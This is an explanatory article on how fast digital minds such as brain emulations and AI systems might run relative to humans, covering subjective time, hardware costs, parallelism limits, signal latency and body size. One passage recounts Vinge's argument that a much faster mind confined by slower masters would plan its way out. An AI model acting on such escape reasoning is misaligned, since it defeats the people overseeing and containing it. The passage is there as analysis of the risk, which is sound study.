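# Speed differences between digital minds and biological humans

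## What it means for a mind to run faster

A digital mind runs on computer hardware, whether it began as a copy of a brain or as an AI. Biological brains all work at roughly the same pace, but computers vary in speed, so a digital mind might think many times faster or slower than a human. A fast one might live through years in hours of outside time. Writers on the future of computing have discussed this possibility since at least the early 1990s, and it bears on economics, politics and whether humans could keep control of faster machines.

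Much of this literature is about digital people, because a human-like mind is easier to reason about than an alien one. A digital person is a detailed simulation of a human being that lives in a virtual environment or acts through machines. Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ* introduces the idea with a 1997 video game in which a simulated version of the football player Jerry Rice runs and catches more or less as the real Rice did. If the simulation improved until the virtual Rice joked with his virtual children and filed his virtual taxes exactly as the real one would, he would be a digital person. A digital person made by scanning a particular brain and simulating its signals is a whole brain emulation, which the economist Robin Hanson calls an "em".

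No digital people exist. Karnofsky would bet that they will be possible one day, but he writes that neuroscientists do not seem anywhere near understanding the brain well enough to create one. Claims about how digital people would live rest on arguments from physics, economics and analogy, and nobody can test them yet.

An em could run at different speeds because it would be a program running on a computer. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes how one might make an em, which Hanson then called an upload. Researchers would identify the small units of a brain (synapses, cells or clusters of cells), record each unit's internal state and connections, and find a good enough rule for how that state changes when other units signal to it. A computer that repeatedly applies the rule to every unit should respond to inputs as the original brain would. Hanson compares this to porting a program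 to a new machine without understanding how the program works.

Suppose each round of calculation advances an em's simulated brain by one millisecond. If the computer takes a millisecond per round, the em runs at the speed of a biological human. If it takes a microsecond, the em runs a thousand times faster, and if it takes a full second, a thousand times slower. The em goes through the same brain states in the same order at any speed, so it thinks the same thoughts. As long as its virtual surroundings keep pace with it, it cannot tell how fast it is running. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) that a general speed-up has, at first glance, no subjective effect on the inhabitants of a computed world. They can notice the difference only by observing something outside that did not speed up with them.

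### Calendar time and subjective time

Call the speed-up factor k. It is the number of units of time that a mind experiences for each unit of calendar time, the time that clocks in the outside world measure:

subjective time = k × calendar time

An unaided human has k = 1. An em at k = 1,000 is a kilo-em.

| Calendar time | Subjective time at k = 10 | at k = 1,000 | at k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
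| 1 second | 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 1 day | 10 days | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
| *Calendar time needed for a subjective century* | *10 years* | *37 days* | *53 minutes* |

At k = 10, a fast mind and a slow one could work on a project together if the fast one were patient. At k = 1,000, when a person goes home for the night, the kilo-em experiences more than a year before the person returns. It experiences a century in about 37 days.

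The factor can also drop below 1, and it can change over a lifetime. Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* describes a digital person who copies himself to meet a deadline at work. The copy writes half of the report and then retires to a community of retired copies, where everyone runs very slowly and therefore cheaply. They hardly notice, because their friends are equally slow. The piece also describes people who go digital because a job offer requires it, since their new colleagues are already digital and nobody at k = 1 could keep up with them.

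For an em, k has an exact meaning because the simulation tracks brain time in milliseconds. An AI that engineers built from scratch has no such counter, so one can only compare how long the AI and a person take to do the same job. The ratio might be 1,000 for reading a contract but 1 for waiting on a laboratory test, so a single k is at best a rough summary of an AI's speed.

The word "subjective" also implies that someone is having the experience. Karnofsky thinks that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a human would be conscious. He imagines replacing his neurons one by one with devices that send exactly the same signals, and argues that he would never notice a change, because noticing would alter his behaviour and the identical signals rule that out. He expects this view to be common among philosophers of mind, though not universal. An unconscious copy that did the same work would,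 he says, be just as productive, so who is right matters little for questions about output, but it matters a great deal for any claim that fast minds have more life to live or more to lose.

### Faster, more numerous, better

People who call digital minds "faster" often mean that there would be very many of them or that they would be cleverer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished speed from both in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about minds that far outperform human ones. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the chapter by the host of an online reading group, describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and improves when someone adds members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot,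 much as humans can do things other animals cannot, but it need not be any quicker at the things humans can do. The summary illustrates the three forms with a baker, who could be better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

Serial speed is the rate at which one line of thought advances, and adding copies of an em does not increase it. One em at k = 1,000 does a thousand days of thinking in a calendar day, as do a thousand ems at k = 1 combined. But the faster em has lived 2.7 years in that day and built each idea on the one before, while the slower ems have had a day each and still have to tell one another what they found. For example, if step ten of a proof depends on step nine, a second mathematician cannot start step ten until step nine is done.

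The reading-group host gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone who runs ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. A group also needs a task it can divide, and its members spend effort communicating. The host infers that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable collective at any task the collective can do. Diversity is the obvious exception, since a group brings together different knowledge and habits of thought. The host replies that a single fast system could try varied approaches at different times. This reply looks weak for digital people, because an em of one mathematician at k = 1,000 has had far more time to study than her colleagues but still has her own blind spots.

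A dispute in the comments under the guide shows why the distinction between adding copies and running faster matters. One participant claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, but did not set out the data in the thread, so the number deserves little weight. The participant blamed the way science is organised, arguing that a field has limited attention and most of what extra researchers produce goes unread. Others answered that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. If attention is the bottleneck, copies would help little, while a community that ran faster as a whole would also read faster and avoid the problem. If the easy discoveries have gone, both copies and speed would run into harder problems.

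Higher-quality thinking is harder to get from speed. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, called a mind that only thinks faster "weakly superhuman" and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living. Presumably it would not, but the example may prove less about humans than it seems to, because a dog does not write things down, invent notation or redesign its own brain, and a fast human might do all three. According to the host's summary, Bostrom thinks the three kinds of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, but each could eventually lead to the others. If so, a large enough advantage in speed would eventually produce higher-quality thinking. This is a conjecture, and nobody has measured a case of it.

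Wilks (2019), a computer scientist lecturing at Gresham College, objected to Bostrom that speed as such is hard to connect with any advance in intelligence. He argued that recognising patterns takes a very large memory with efficient and reliable retrieval, and that raw speed can always be increased with enough parallelism. The remark about parallelism conflates two things that the kilo-em example separates. More processors finish more independent calculations per second, but they do not speed up a sequence in which each step has to wait for the last. The point about memory is a good one, because someone who never retrieves the relevant fact will reach the same dead end at k = 1,000, only a thousand times sooner.

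### How the idea developed

An early attempt to put numbers on accelerated thought was about copies. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked what would happen once machines could do the work of computer scientists. Let c be the size of the research community, human and artificial, starting at 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

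dc/dt = R·x  and  d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Money buys researchers, at a price that falls as x rises, and researchers make x rise faster. Solomonoff set A at about 0.17, so that a community of constant size would double computing power per dollar every four years, as he took it to be doing at the time. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because growth depends on the square of c, the community becomes infinite at a finite date. At R = 0.1, which means spending enough each year to buy a tenth of the original community at starting prices, this takes about 11 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail near that point, and claimed only that the community would become at least a hundred times larger. He wrote that even with that growth, society might have to absorb in a single year as many advances as in the previous hundred, which had included relativity,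 aeroplanes, lasers and computers.

The researchers in this model think no faster than before. The hundredfold pace comes from having more of them and assuming that progress is proportional to their number, the assumption the reading group was debating. In an afterthought, Solomonoff himself moved away from this assumption, arguing that a machine with n times the capacity should be worth much more than n separate machines. He thought it better to have "two experts in the same head", because human scientists share ideas through the narrow channel of speech, while the parts of one large machine would have rapid access to each other in every detail.

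Vinge, a novelist and mathematician, brought speed itself into the discussion. Most animals adapt no faster than natural selection works, whereas humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such trials faster still would open a comparable gap. To argue that nobody could safely confine such a machine, he asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly. He was sure the prisoner would find a way out after some years of planning, and five years for the prisoner would be under three minutes for the masters. Still, he guessed that a "weakly superhuman" mind, one that was only faster, would burn out within weeks of outside time, and he expected the real change to come from minds of higher quality.

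A year later, Hanson described daily life for a fast upload. The world would seem sluggish, computers slow, and the Earth bigger because of communication delays. Uploads running at different speeds would grow apart in age and experience. One of his examples is an upload with a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall, which thinks and moves about 260 times faster than a person and lives under an artificial sun that rises and sets 260 times a day. He was also more cautious than some later writers about the demand for speed. The first uploads would work among ordinary people, on processes tuned to human speed, so running much faster might not justify the cost of the hardware. High speeds would make more sense once whole communities of uploads had adopted them.

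The best-known figures come from a passage in Bostrom's book that Milan quotes at length in *On the potential of superfast minds*. At k = 10,000, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At k = 1,000,000, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is sound, though it doesn't show that anyone could build a mind this fast. Four hours at the lower speed come to about four and a half years, and eight hours at the higher speed come to a little over 900 years. Bostrom also describes watching a friend's dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours at k = 10,000. That is a slight overestimate, since a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would be an hour and a quarter for the observer.

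Hanson returned to the subject with *The Age of Em* (2016), a book that tries to predict how a society of emulations would work. It inspired much of Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), although Karnofsky finds the book too specific in many places and does not expect a real world of digital people to resemble it much. He assumes that digital people are just like present-day humans, except that they live in virtual environments and can be copied and run at different speeds. He then says that they could be sped up "perhaps by thousands or millions of times". His only support for this figure is a footnote citing a passage on computation in chapter 6 of *The Age of Em*. He does not make his own estimate or explain why we should expect millions rather than tens.

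Karnofsky's argument for his main conclusion, explosive economic growth, works with copying alone, though speed would strengthen it. For instance, he borrows Hanson's idea that managers could speed up or slow down whole teams so that every part of a project is ready on time. Other claims depend more on speed. In the FAQ, he expects digital people to become the dominant political and military players because of their numbers and running speeds, so it matters there whether k is 10 or a million.

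Claims of large speedups have since shifted from emulations to AI. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, refers readers to the book's first chapter for the claim that machine superintelligences running on existing hardware would likely think at least 10,000 times faster than humans. Whether any hardware could run a human-like mind that fast, and at what price, is a question for physics and engineering. Even if it could, a subjective century of thought might produce much less than a century's worth of historical change, because experiments and other people would proceed at their old pace. Most of those people would, at least at first, be biological humans at k = 1, who would still have to earn a living, hold on to their property and have a say in what happens.

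## What sets the speed of a digital mind, and what it costs

The usual argument that digital minds could be very fast starts from how slowly nerves carry signals. Hanson (2016) makes this argument in the *Scales* chapter of *The Age of Em*. Human nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, between one million and 300 million times faster. If brains are slow mainly because their signals take a long time to arrive, an electronic brain of the same size could be faster by the same ratio.

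Only the lower figure can apply to a whole brain. The higher one is based on the slowest fibres, but an em's fastest fibres would have to speed up by the same factor, and at k = 300,000,000 their signals would have to travel at 120 times the speed of light. A computer with the size and layout of a brain can therefore run at up to about k = 1,000,000. A smaller one could run proportionally faster because its signals would have less far to travel.

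Neurons also take time to respond once a signal arrives. Hanson gives about 20 milliseconds for a real neuron, while the fastest circuits can switch in one and a half trillionths of a second, about 10 billion times faster. An em could not gain that full speedup, because working out whether a simulated neuron should fire takes many switching cycles in a row. If it took 10,000 cycles, the em would still run about a million times faster than a person. Hanson thinks this is feasible because quite complex parallel programs can run in 10,000 cycles, but the number is an example and nobody knows the real one. He adds that energy and cooling must be cheap enough for anyone to want to use the fastest circuits.

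*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument for its figure of 10,000. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if each neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in series, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a human. The argument is about what physics permits, and it covers only passing on a spike, not deciding whether to fire. Scientists have not agreed on how many transistors that decision needs, although the page considers it unlikely to take well over a thousand steps in series.

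The page's conclusion about "current hardware" is true of transistors but misleading about computers. Today's computers keep the states of simulated neurons in memory instead of giving each neuron its own circuit. Fetching those states, updating them and sending the results to other chips takes far longer than a transistor needs to switch. Running a brain at transistor speed would require designing a new kind of machine.

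### How the cost depends on speed

A brain's neurons all work at the same time, and each is slow by electronic standards. One processor can therefore simulate many neurons in turn and still match the brain's speed. To double an em's speed, an engineer gives each processor half as many neurons and uses twice as many processors. The em then costs twice as much per calendar hour but experiences two hours in that time, so each hour of experience costs the same as before.

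Adding processors speeds up a digital mind only up to a point, because the processors spend more and more of their time waiting for one another. Going faster then requires circuits that switch faster and give off more heat. Hanson calls the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional to speed the "top cheap" speed. Assuming highly parallel hardware specialised for emulation, he expects costs to be proportional at least from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. He expects working emulations, or "ems", to typically run about a thousand times faster than humans. Heat is still a serious problem in his scenario, where cooling pipes fill about half the volume of an em city.

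A faster em needs more processors, but it does not have more memories to store. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains what follows from this. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power and about the same amount of memory. Below the top cheap speed, then,

cost per calendar hour = P × k + M

where P is the price of enough computing to run at human speed for an hour, and M is the price of holding the em's brain state in memory for an hour. Dividing by k gives the price of experience:

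cost per subjective hour = P + M/k

When computing makes up nearly all of an em's calendar cost, halving its speed nearly halves that cost. At speed k = M/P, the computing cost equals the fixed cost, so halving the speed saves only a quarter of the total. At a tenth of that speed, halving the speed saves less than 5%.

Hanson reasoned that the slowest ems would run at roughly the speed where the two terms are equal. To calculate that speed, he asked Grace, who worked at the research group AI Impacts, for estimates of the brain's memory and computing capacity. His answer spanned eight orders of magnitude, from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth. An em that had run at the middle speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about 1.4 years. The calculation assumes that the prices of computing and memory will keep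 roughly the ratio they had in 2015.

This explains why the retired copies in Karnofsky's sketch could live so cheaply. A retired em at k = 0.01 costs about a hundredth as much per calendar year as it would at human speed, so it can reach a distant date on a small budget. But each subjective year still requires a full year's worth of computing, plus a century of memory storage, so slowing down doesn't give the em more subjective time for the same money.

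### An estimate for present chips

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong post, gives a much lower top speed, about five times that of a human. Its author, who worked with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, says that the ideas are their own and the main text was extensively edited, but that Claude wrote most of the appendices, which are less polished. The detailed hardware calculation is in one of those appendices, so its inputs need checking.

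Most of them come from *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field that describes two model brains of different complexity. The post uses the more complex one, which divides each neuron into five compartments, each with its own equations for electrical currents, and has synapses that become temporarily stronger or weaker with use. This brain has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, all updated every 0.1 milliseconds. Running it at human speed takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per second, 98% of them for synapses.

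The post measures hardware in H100s, a graphics processor (GPU) that AI companies use in large numbers. An H100 performs 67 trillion general-purpose operations per second, so simulating the brain would take about 209,000 of them. The chip also has much faster units for multiplying matrices, but the calculations in a brain simulation are too irregular to use them. Moving the data would require even more GPUs. If they had to fetch every synapse from memory at every step, the simulation would need about nine million, or several hundred thousand under generous assumptions about reusing data.

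Most of this work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so nothing happens in more than 99.9% of synapse updates. A program can wait until a spike reaches a synapse and then calculate the synapse's current state. The post's estimate is that this would make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster, after overheads. Storing numbers at half the usual precision doubles the speed again. Adding long-term learning, which the original model lacks, reduces the speedup somewhat and roughly doubles the memory needed per synapse.

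With these changes, the limit becomes the GPUs' memory capacity instead of their calculation speed. The central estimate is about 2 petabytes of brain state, and each GPU has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing that state would take 25,000 GPUs. The post uses a round figure of 20,000.

An em can run only as fast as its GPUs can compute each time step. At human speed, they have 100 microseconds to compute each 0.1-millisecond step, and at N times human speed they have 100/N microseconds. Each of the 20,000 GPUs simulates 4.3 million neurons, and each neuron takes about 345 operations per step. At half precision, a GPU performs about 130 trillion operations per second, so the neurons alone take about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, each step has to finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for the synapses and for communication between GPUs. At ten times human speed, it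 has to finish in 10 microseconds, which is less than the neuron calculations take.

At $2 per GPU per hour, the em costs $40,000 per calendar hour, with a range of $20,000 to $80,000. The post compares this with a senior knowledge worker at $200 an hour. An em running at one to five times human speed would cost $8,000 to $40,000 per hour of work, or 40 to 200 times as much as the human. The post forecasts that the world's AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, enough to run 2,000 such ems if the chips did nothing else.

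The memory term, M, makes up almost all of this em's cost. It needs the GPUs to hold its brain at any speed, so extra speed is nearly free up to about k = 5, and slowing down saves nothing. In Hanson's calculation, memory became the main cost only at around a ten-billionth of human speed. The two results differ largely because they involve different kinds of memory. A fast simulation needs its synapses in expensive memory beside the processors, but a very slow em could keep them on cheap disks and load a few at a time.

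### How well the estimate holds up

Zanichelli and colleagues support most of the inputs. They give 0.1 milliseconds as the typical time step and find that memory and the links between chips, rather than processing power, are the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. They also confirm that neither of their models includes long-term changes to synapses, so emulations built on them could not form new memories.

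They are more optimistic about existing machines. They estimate that a human brain of this complexity is within reach of Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s, which has a theoretical peak of over 100 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. But according to the post, this peak includes the matrix units, and without them the cluster could manage only about 13 × 10¹⁸, slightly less than the 14 × 10¹⁸ that the unmodified model requires.

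The largest uncertainty is how much biological detail an em needs. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) that put the requirements for a human brain between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations per second. They warn that realistic neurons might need hundreds of compartments each, rather than five. With a hundred compartments, the neuron calculations would take 20 times as long, about 220 microseconds per step, and the em would run at less than half human speed on the same GPUs.

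The estimate could also be too low. The figure of 20,000 GPUs depends on deleting many of the brain's weakest synapses, which nobody has shown to be harmless in a simulation of this kind. If those synapses must be kept, the em needs about 40,000 GPUs. Each GPU would then have half as many neurons to update, so the calculation would take under 6 microseconds and ten times human speed might become possible. The post therefore rules out 10x only for the cheaper, 20,000-GPU em.

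Simulations so far give little support for even five times human speed. According to the post, the largest existing simulation, from 2024, used 14,000 GPUs to run 86 billion simplified neurons at about 1/120 of real time. Reaching five times human speed would require running 600 times faster, with more complicated neurons and less than 1.5 times as many GPUs. Most of the speedup would have to come from skipping idle synapses, and no published benchmark tests how well that works across tens of thousands of GPUs.

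A digital mind that did not copy a brain's biology might be far cheaper than one that did. The post cites Joseph Carlsmith's (2020) central estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second could match the brain's cognitive work. Eight H100s could supply that for about $16 an hour. Carlsmith's report, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, adds that the computer would need enough memory and memory bandwidth, and that someone would have to work out how to create the mind.

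### Whether five and a million conflict

Hanson's figure of a million and the post's figure of five are for different machines. Hanson imagines mature hardware designed for emulation, perhaps with a circuit for every neuron. The post assumes existing AI chips at current hourly prices. Both figures could be right. If so, the first ems would run at around human speed or slower, and much faster ones would appear only after someone had paid to develop specialised hardware.

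Ordinary progress in chips would close the gap slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing power has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, a thousandfold improvement would take about 13 years for processing power, 29 for memory bandwidth and 41 for the links.

The time step casts some doubt on Hanson's figure, though. At k = 1,000,000, a machine has a ten-billionth of a second for each 0.1-millisecond step, enough for about 67 switches of the fastest circuit he mentions. In that time it has to carry out some 345 operations per neuron and deliver the results. This may still be possible, since many of the operations could run in parallel and special circuits might replace some of them, but there is much less room than "10,000 cycles" suggests. A million looks like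 an optimistic limit for an em with this level of detail. At a thousand, the machine would have time for about 67,000 switches per step.

### Dividing one brain among many processors

How close an em could get to such speeds depends on how many processors can usefully share the work of simulating one brain. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on technology, debated this with several others online. One participant argued that because physics is local, the simulated brain could be divided into small cubes, with each cube's machine exchanging signals only with the machines that handle the six adjacent cubes. A million machines might then make the brain run 500,000 times faster.

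Branwen thought that the machines would spend nearly all their time waiting for each other's signals. Spreading a language model with 173 billion parameters over 173 billion processors would not make it run 173 billion times faster, and a brain has the same problem. Once every neuron has its own processor, the work cannot be divided further. Large parts of the brain that could run without waiting for one another would in effect be separate brains.

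The other participant answered that data centres have perhaps 100,000 processors and a brain has 100 billion neurons, so that limit was far off. Branwen pointed to chips that already have circuits for individual neurons. A system of 768 Loihi chips, for example, has about 100 million such circuits. The participant had not known so much parallel hardware existed and became less sure that early ems would gain speed almost in proportion to the number of processors.

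A third person worried that moving data between machines would limit the speed. Most neurons have a great many connections, so each machine might need information from most of the brain at every step. Using two machines to double the speed would then quadruple the traffic, since both would need all the data in half the time. In an example with simple, invented numbers, the gains ended at about three times the original speed. Someone replied that nerve signals are slow, so information from a distant part of the brain cannot matter immediately. The third person agreed that this would greatly ease the problem but not remove it. Dividing a brain into smaller cubes gives each cube more surface for its volume, so each machine has to communicate more for every calculation it does.

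The slowness of nerve signals also weakens the LessWrong post's assumption that all the GPUs synchronise after every step. Even the fastest nerve fibres take a millisecond, or ten steps, to carry a signal 12 centimetres, so GPUs simulating regions that far apart could exchange signals once every ten steps without changing anything the em does. GPUs simulating neighbouring neurons would still have to communicate much more often.

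Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* describes a limit on the speed of any computation. Every calculation has a critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the result of the one before. A single processor takes about N steps to add N numbers. N processors can add pairs of numbers at once, then pairs of those sums, and finish in about log N steps. Calculating how three bodies move under gravity allows no such shortcut, because each position depends on the last. This limit is the cause of Amdahl's law, which states that speeding up one part of a task helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time.

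An em's critical path is its sequence of time steps, 10,000 for each subjective second. More processors can shorten the calculations within a step, but they can't begin the next step until they have the signals it depends on. The table shows the effect using the post's figures. It assumes that exchanging signals takes either 9 microseconds per step (the time left over at five times human speed) or 1 microsecond (roughly one round trip across a network, according to the post).

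| GPUs | Calculation per step | Speed with a 9-microsecond exchange | Cost per subjective hour at that speed | Speed with a 1-microsecond exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 11 microseconds | 5x | $8,000 | 8x |
| 40,000 | 5.5 microseconds | 7x | $12,000 | 15x |
| 200,000 | 1.1 microseconds | 10x | $40,000 | 48x |
| No limit | Almost none | 11x | No limit | 100x |

With the slower data exchange, ten times as many GPUs only double the speed, so each hour of experience costs five times as much. The highest speed this machine can reach cheaply is therefore in the single digits. Faster exchange raises that limit considerably, so a compact, purpose-built machine could be much faster than a hall full of GPUs. The actual gains from adding GPUs would be smaller than the table shows, because larger clusters usually take longer to exchange data.

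Branwen also pointed out that processors become less efficient as their clock speed rises, so making one em's hardware run a thousand times faster would cost far more than a thousand times as much. He expected ems to settle into tiers, with a few running at extreme speeds for tasks that justify the price, much as some financial traders pay for chains of microwave towers to save a millisecond. Hanson's top cheap speed already allows for costs of this kind, so any disagreement between the two is about how high that speed would be.

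### Physical limits

Fast computers have to be small, because nothing in them can travel faster than light. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and 300 nanometres in a femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond. Parts that need to interact within a cycle of length t can be at most c × t apart, where c is the speed of light, or half that if a signal has to make a round trip.

The fastest nerve fibres carry a signal across a 15-centimetre brain in about 1.25 milliseconds, so a machine running an em at a speed-up of k has to carry the same signal from end to end in 1.25/k milliseconds. If its signals travel at half the speed of light, the machine can be up to 190 metres across at k = 1,000, but only 19 centimetres across at k = 1,000,000. The speed of light would therefore not limit the hall full of GPUs until around a thousand times human speed, and its networks and memory would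 limit it long before that.

The fundamental physical limits on speed are much higher. A physical system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change between two completely distinct states, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Sandberg cites a calculation that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer at this limit would perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, though its matter would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang. Ordinary matter begins to break up above about 10¹⁵ transitions per second, because each transition then involves more energy than the bonds between atoms can withstand. Sandberg puts present computers about five orders of magnitude below that rate.

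Chips may keep getting cheaper even if they stop getting faster. Sandberg fitted curves to past growth in computing operations per second per dollar, on the pessimistic assumption that growth must eventually end. The median curve had about 20 orders of magnitude of growth left, and there was a 95% probability of at least another factor of 100,000. If memory got cheaper by as much as processing did, that factor of 100,000 would cut the cost of an em from $40,000 an hour to 40 cents. This would make ems plentiful but would not make each one think faster, since a cheaper network does not necessarily deliver a signal sooner.

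### How fast AI systems run now

Language models are the fastest machines now doing work that resembles human thought. They produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of a word in English. Commercial services often generate tens or hundreds of tokens per second for each user, and some models exceed a thousand on specialised chips.

At 1,000 tokens per second, a model writes about 45,000 words a minute. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute and read silently at roughly 240, so the model writes some 300 times faster than a person talks and nearly 190 times faster than a person reads. Measuring in bits gives a similar ratio. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information per second. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, so the model produces about 4,000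 bits per second, some 400 times the human rate.

The human figures measure how fast people express or take in words, and most human thinking never becomes words, so they don't establish that such a model has a k of 300 or 400. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then moves a bishop has conveyed only a few bits.

The amount of thinking per token also varies, so token rates alone don't show how quickly different models solve problems. Many current models write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer. If a model generates 1,000 tokens per second but needs 30,000 tokens to solve a problem that takes a person one minute, it finishes in 30 seconds, only twice as fast as the person. A smaller model would generate tokens more quickly, but it might need more of them or fail to solve the problem.

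Published rates can also combine the output for many users. A data centre that generates a million tokens per second may be serving 10,000 users at 100 tokens per second each, and only the rate per user measures serial speed. A model's lead over a person may be much larger in reading than in writing, because the model can process the words of a document in parallel but has to generate its answer one token after another.

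The remaining way to compare an AI's speed with a human's is to time whole jobs done to the same standard, and here the token rate may matter little. Suppose a programmer takes an hour to fix a bug and an AI takes six minutes, five of which it spends waiting for the software's tests to run. The AI is ten times faster than the programmer. Doubling its token rate would save half a minute, making it about eleven times faster than the programmer.

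## Distance, delay and dealings between fast and slow minds

To a kilo-em, a half-hour drive across a city takes about three weeks, and a ten-hour flight lasts almost fourteen months. Such a mind would rather send messages than travel, but message delays also feel a thousand times longer to it. Latency, the time between sending a signal and receiving the answer, can never be shorter than the time light needs to go there and back, so beyond a certain point the only way to reduce it is to move closer.

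For a mind at k = 3,600, light takes a subjective hour, instead of a second, to cover 300,000 kilometres. The physicist Strassler remarked, in a post praising Skype, that ordinary life would not obviously change much if light were this slow. Long-distance calls would suffer, because light would need eight minutes to reach the other side of the world and return.

### How close two minds must be

Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, described how far apart two ems could be and still feel that they were in the same virtual room. The fastest human reactions take about 0.1 seconds, and people hardly notice delays shorter than that. A kilo-em reacts in a thousandth of the time, 0.1 milliseconds. Light covers 30 kilometres in 0.1 milliseconds, and the signal has to go out and come back, so the other em can be at most 15 kilometres away. In general,

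meeting distance = (speed of light × 0.1 seconds) / 2k ≈ 15,000 km / k

This formula reproduces the distances in Hanson's talk, which are about 1,000 kilometres at k = 16, 60 kilometres at k = 256 and one metre at k = 16 million.

The limit is approximate. Sandberg notes that optical fibre carries signals at about 70% of the speed of light, which cuts the kilo-em's 15 kilometres to about 10. But people on the telephone generally tolerate a round-trip delay of 0.3 seconds, so a kilo-em could talk by radio to someone 45 kilometres away. Either way, kilo-ems could chat across a large city but not across a country.

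The far side of the Earth is 20,000 kilometres away. A signal through fibre takes about 0.2 seconds to get there and back, even if the cable is perfectly straight and there are no other delays. A human on a call might notice a slight hesitation, but a kilo-em would experience a wait of more than three minutes after each remark, so it would probably send long messages and do something else while it waited.

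Delays are even longer in space. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, which is 43 minutes for a kilo-em, an emulated mind running at 1,000 times human speed. A seven-month flight to Mars would last nearly 600 subjective years. For this reason, the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em* places Hanson's whole em civilisation on Earth.

### Bodies, senses and machines

Most ems would not have a physical body. Hanson guesses that about 80% of their work would be office work in virtual reality, where a fast em and a slow one can appear to be the same size. The other 20% or so would involve physical bodies, and he argues that a faster mind needs a smaller body.

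Human limbs can't move back and forth more than about ten times a second, which roughly matches our reaction time of 0.1 seconds. A kilo-em in a human-sized body would spend nearly all its time waiting for its arms to move. Smaller bodies move faster, just as a metal ruler shrunk to half its size in every dimension vibrates twice as fast. For limbs to move k times faster, the body must be about k times shorter, so a person 1.7 metres tall becomes a kilo-em 1.7 millimetres tall. Hanson's 7-millimetre upload from 1994, which ran 260 times faster than a person, fits this rule.

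Hanson points out that gravity would seem weaker and winds stronger to an em of this size. An object takes about 0.02 seconds to fall 1.7 millimetres, so a kilo-em that dropped something from head height would wait nearly 20 subjective seconds for it to land. Wind pushes on a body's surface, and shrinking a body reduces its surface much less than its weight, so a light breeze could carry the em away.

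The rule also stops being useful at very high speeds. At k = 16 million, a matching body would be a ten-thousandth of a millimetre tall, about the size of a virus. Even a kilo-em's computer would probably not fit inside its body. The em would then have to control the body remotely, from within the same 15 kilometres.

Fast minds would also have trouble seeing. Sandberg explains that if light of intensity I reaches a sensor that takes f samples a second, each sample receives I/f units of energy. A kilo-em that took a thousand times as many images per second would get a thousandth of the light in each. An office lit at 500 lux would look as dim as 0.5 lux, a little brighter than a landscape under a full moon. The images would also be grainy, because light arrives in separate photons at random intervals. The photon count typically varies by about 1% for a pixel that collects 10,000 photons on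 average, but by about 32% for one that collects 10.

More sensitive cameras and stronger lamps would help, but tiny eyes would make the problem worse. A pupil 3 micrometres wide, a thousandth of the usual human width, blurs together any two objects less than about 12 degrees apart, roughly the width of a fist at arm's length. A kilo-em with a two-millimetre body would therefore need larger cameras outside its body to see its surroundings in any detail.

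Large machines respond slowly to a fast mind's commands. In Sandberg's model, the time between sending a command and detecting the response is

delay = (2/v + K) × L

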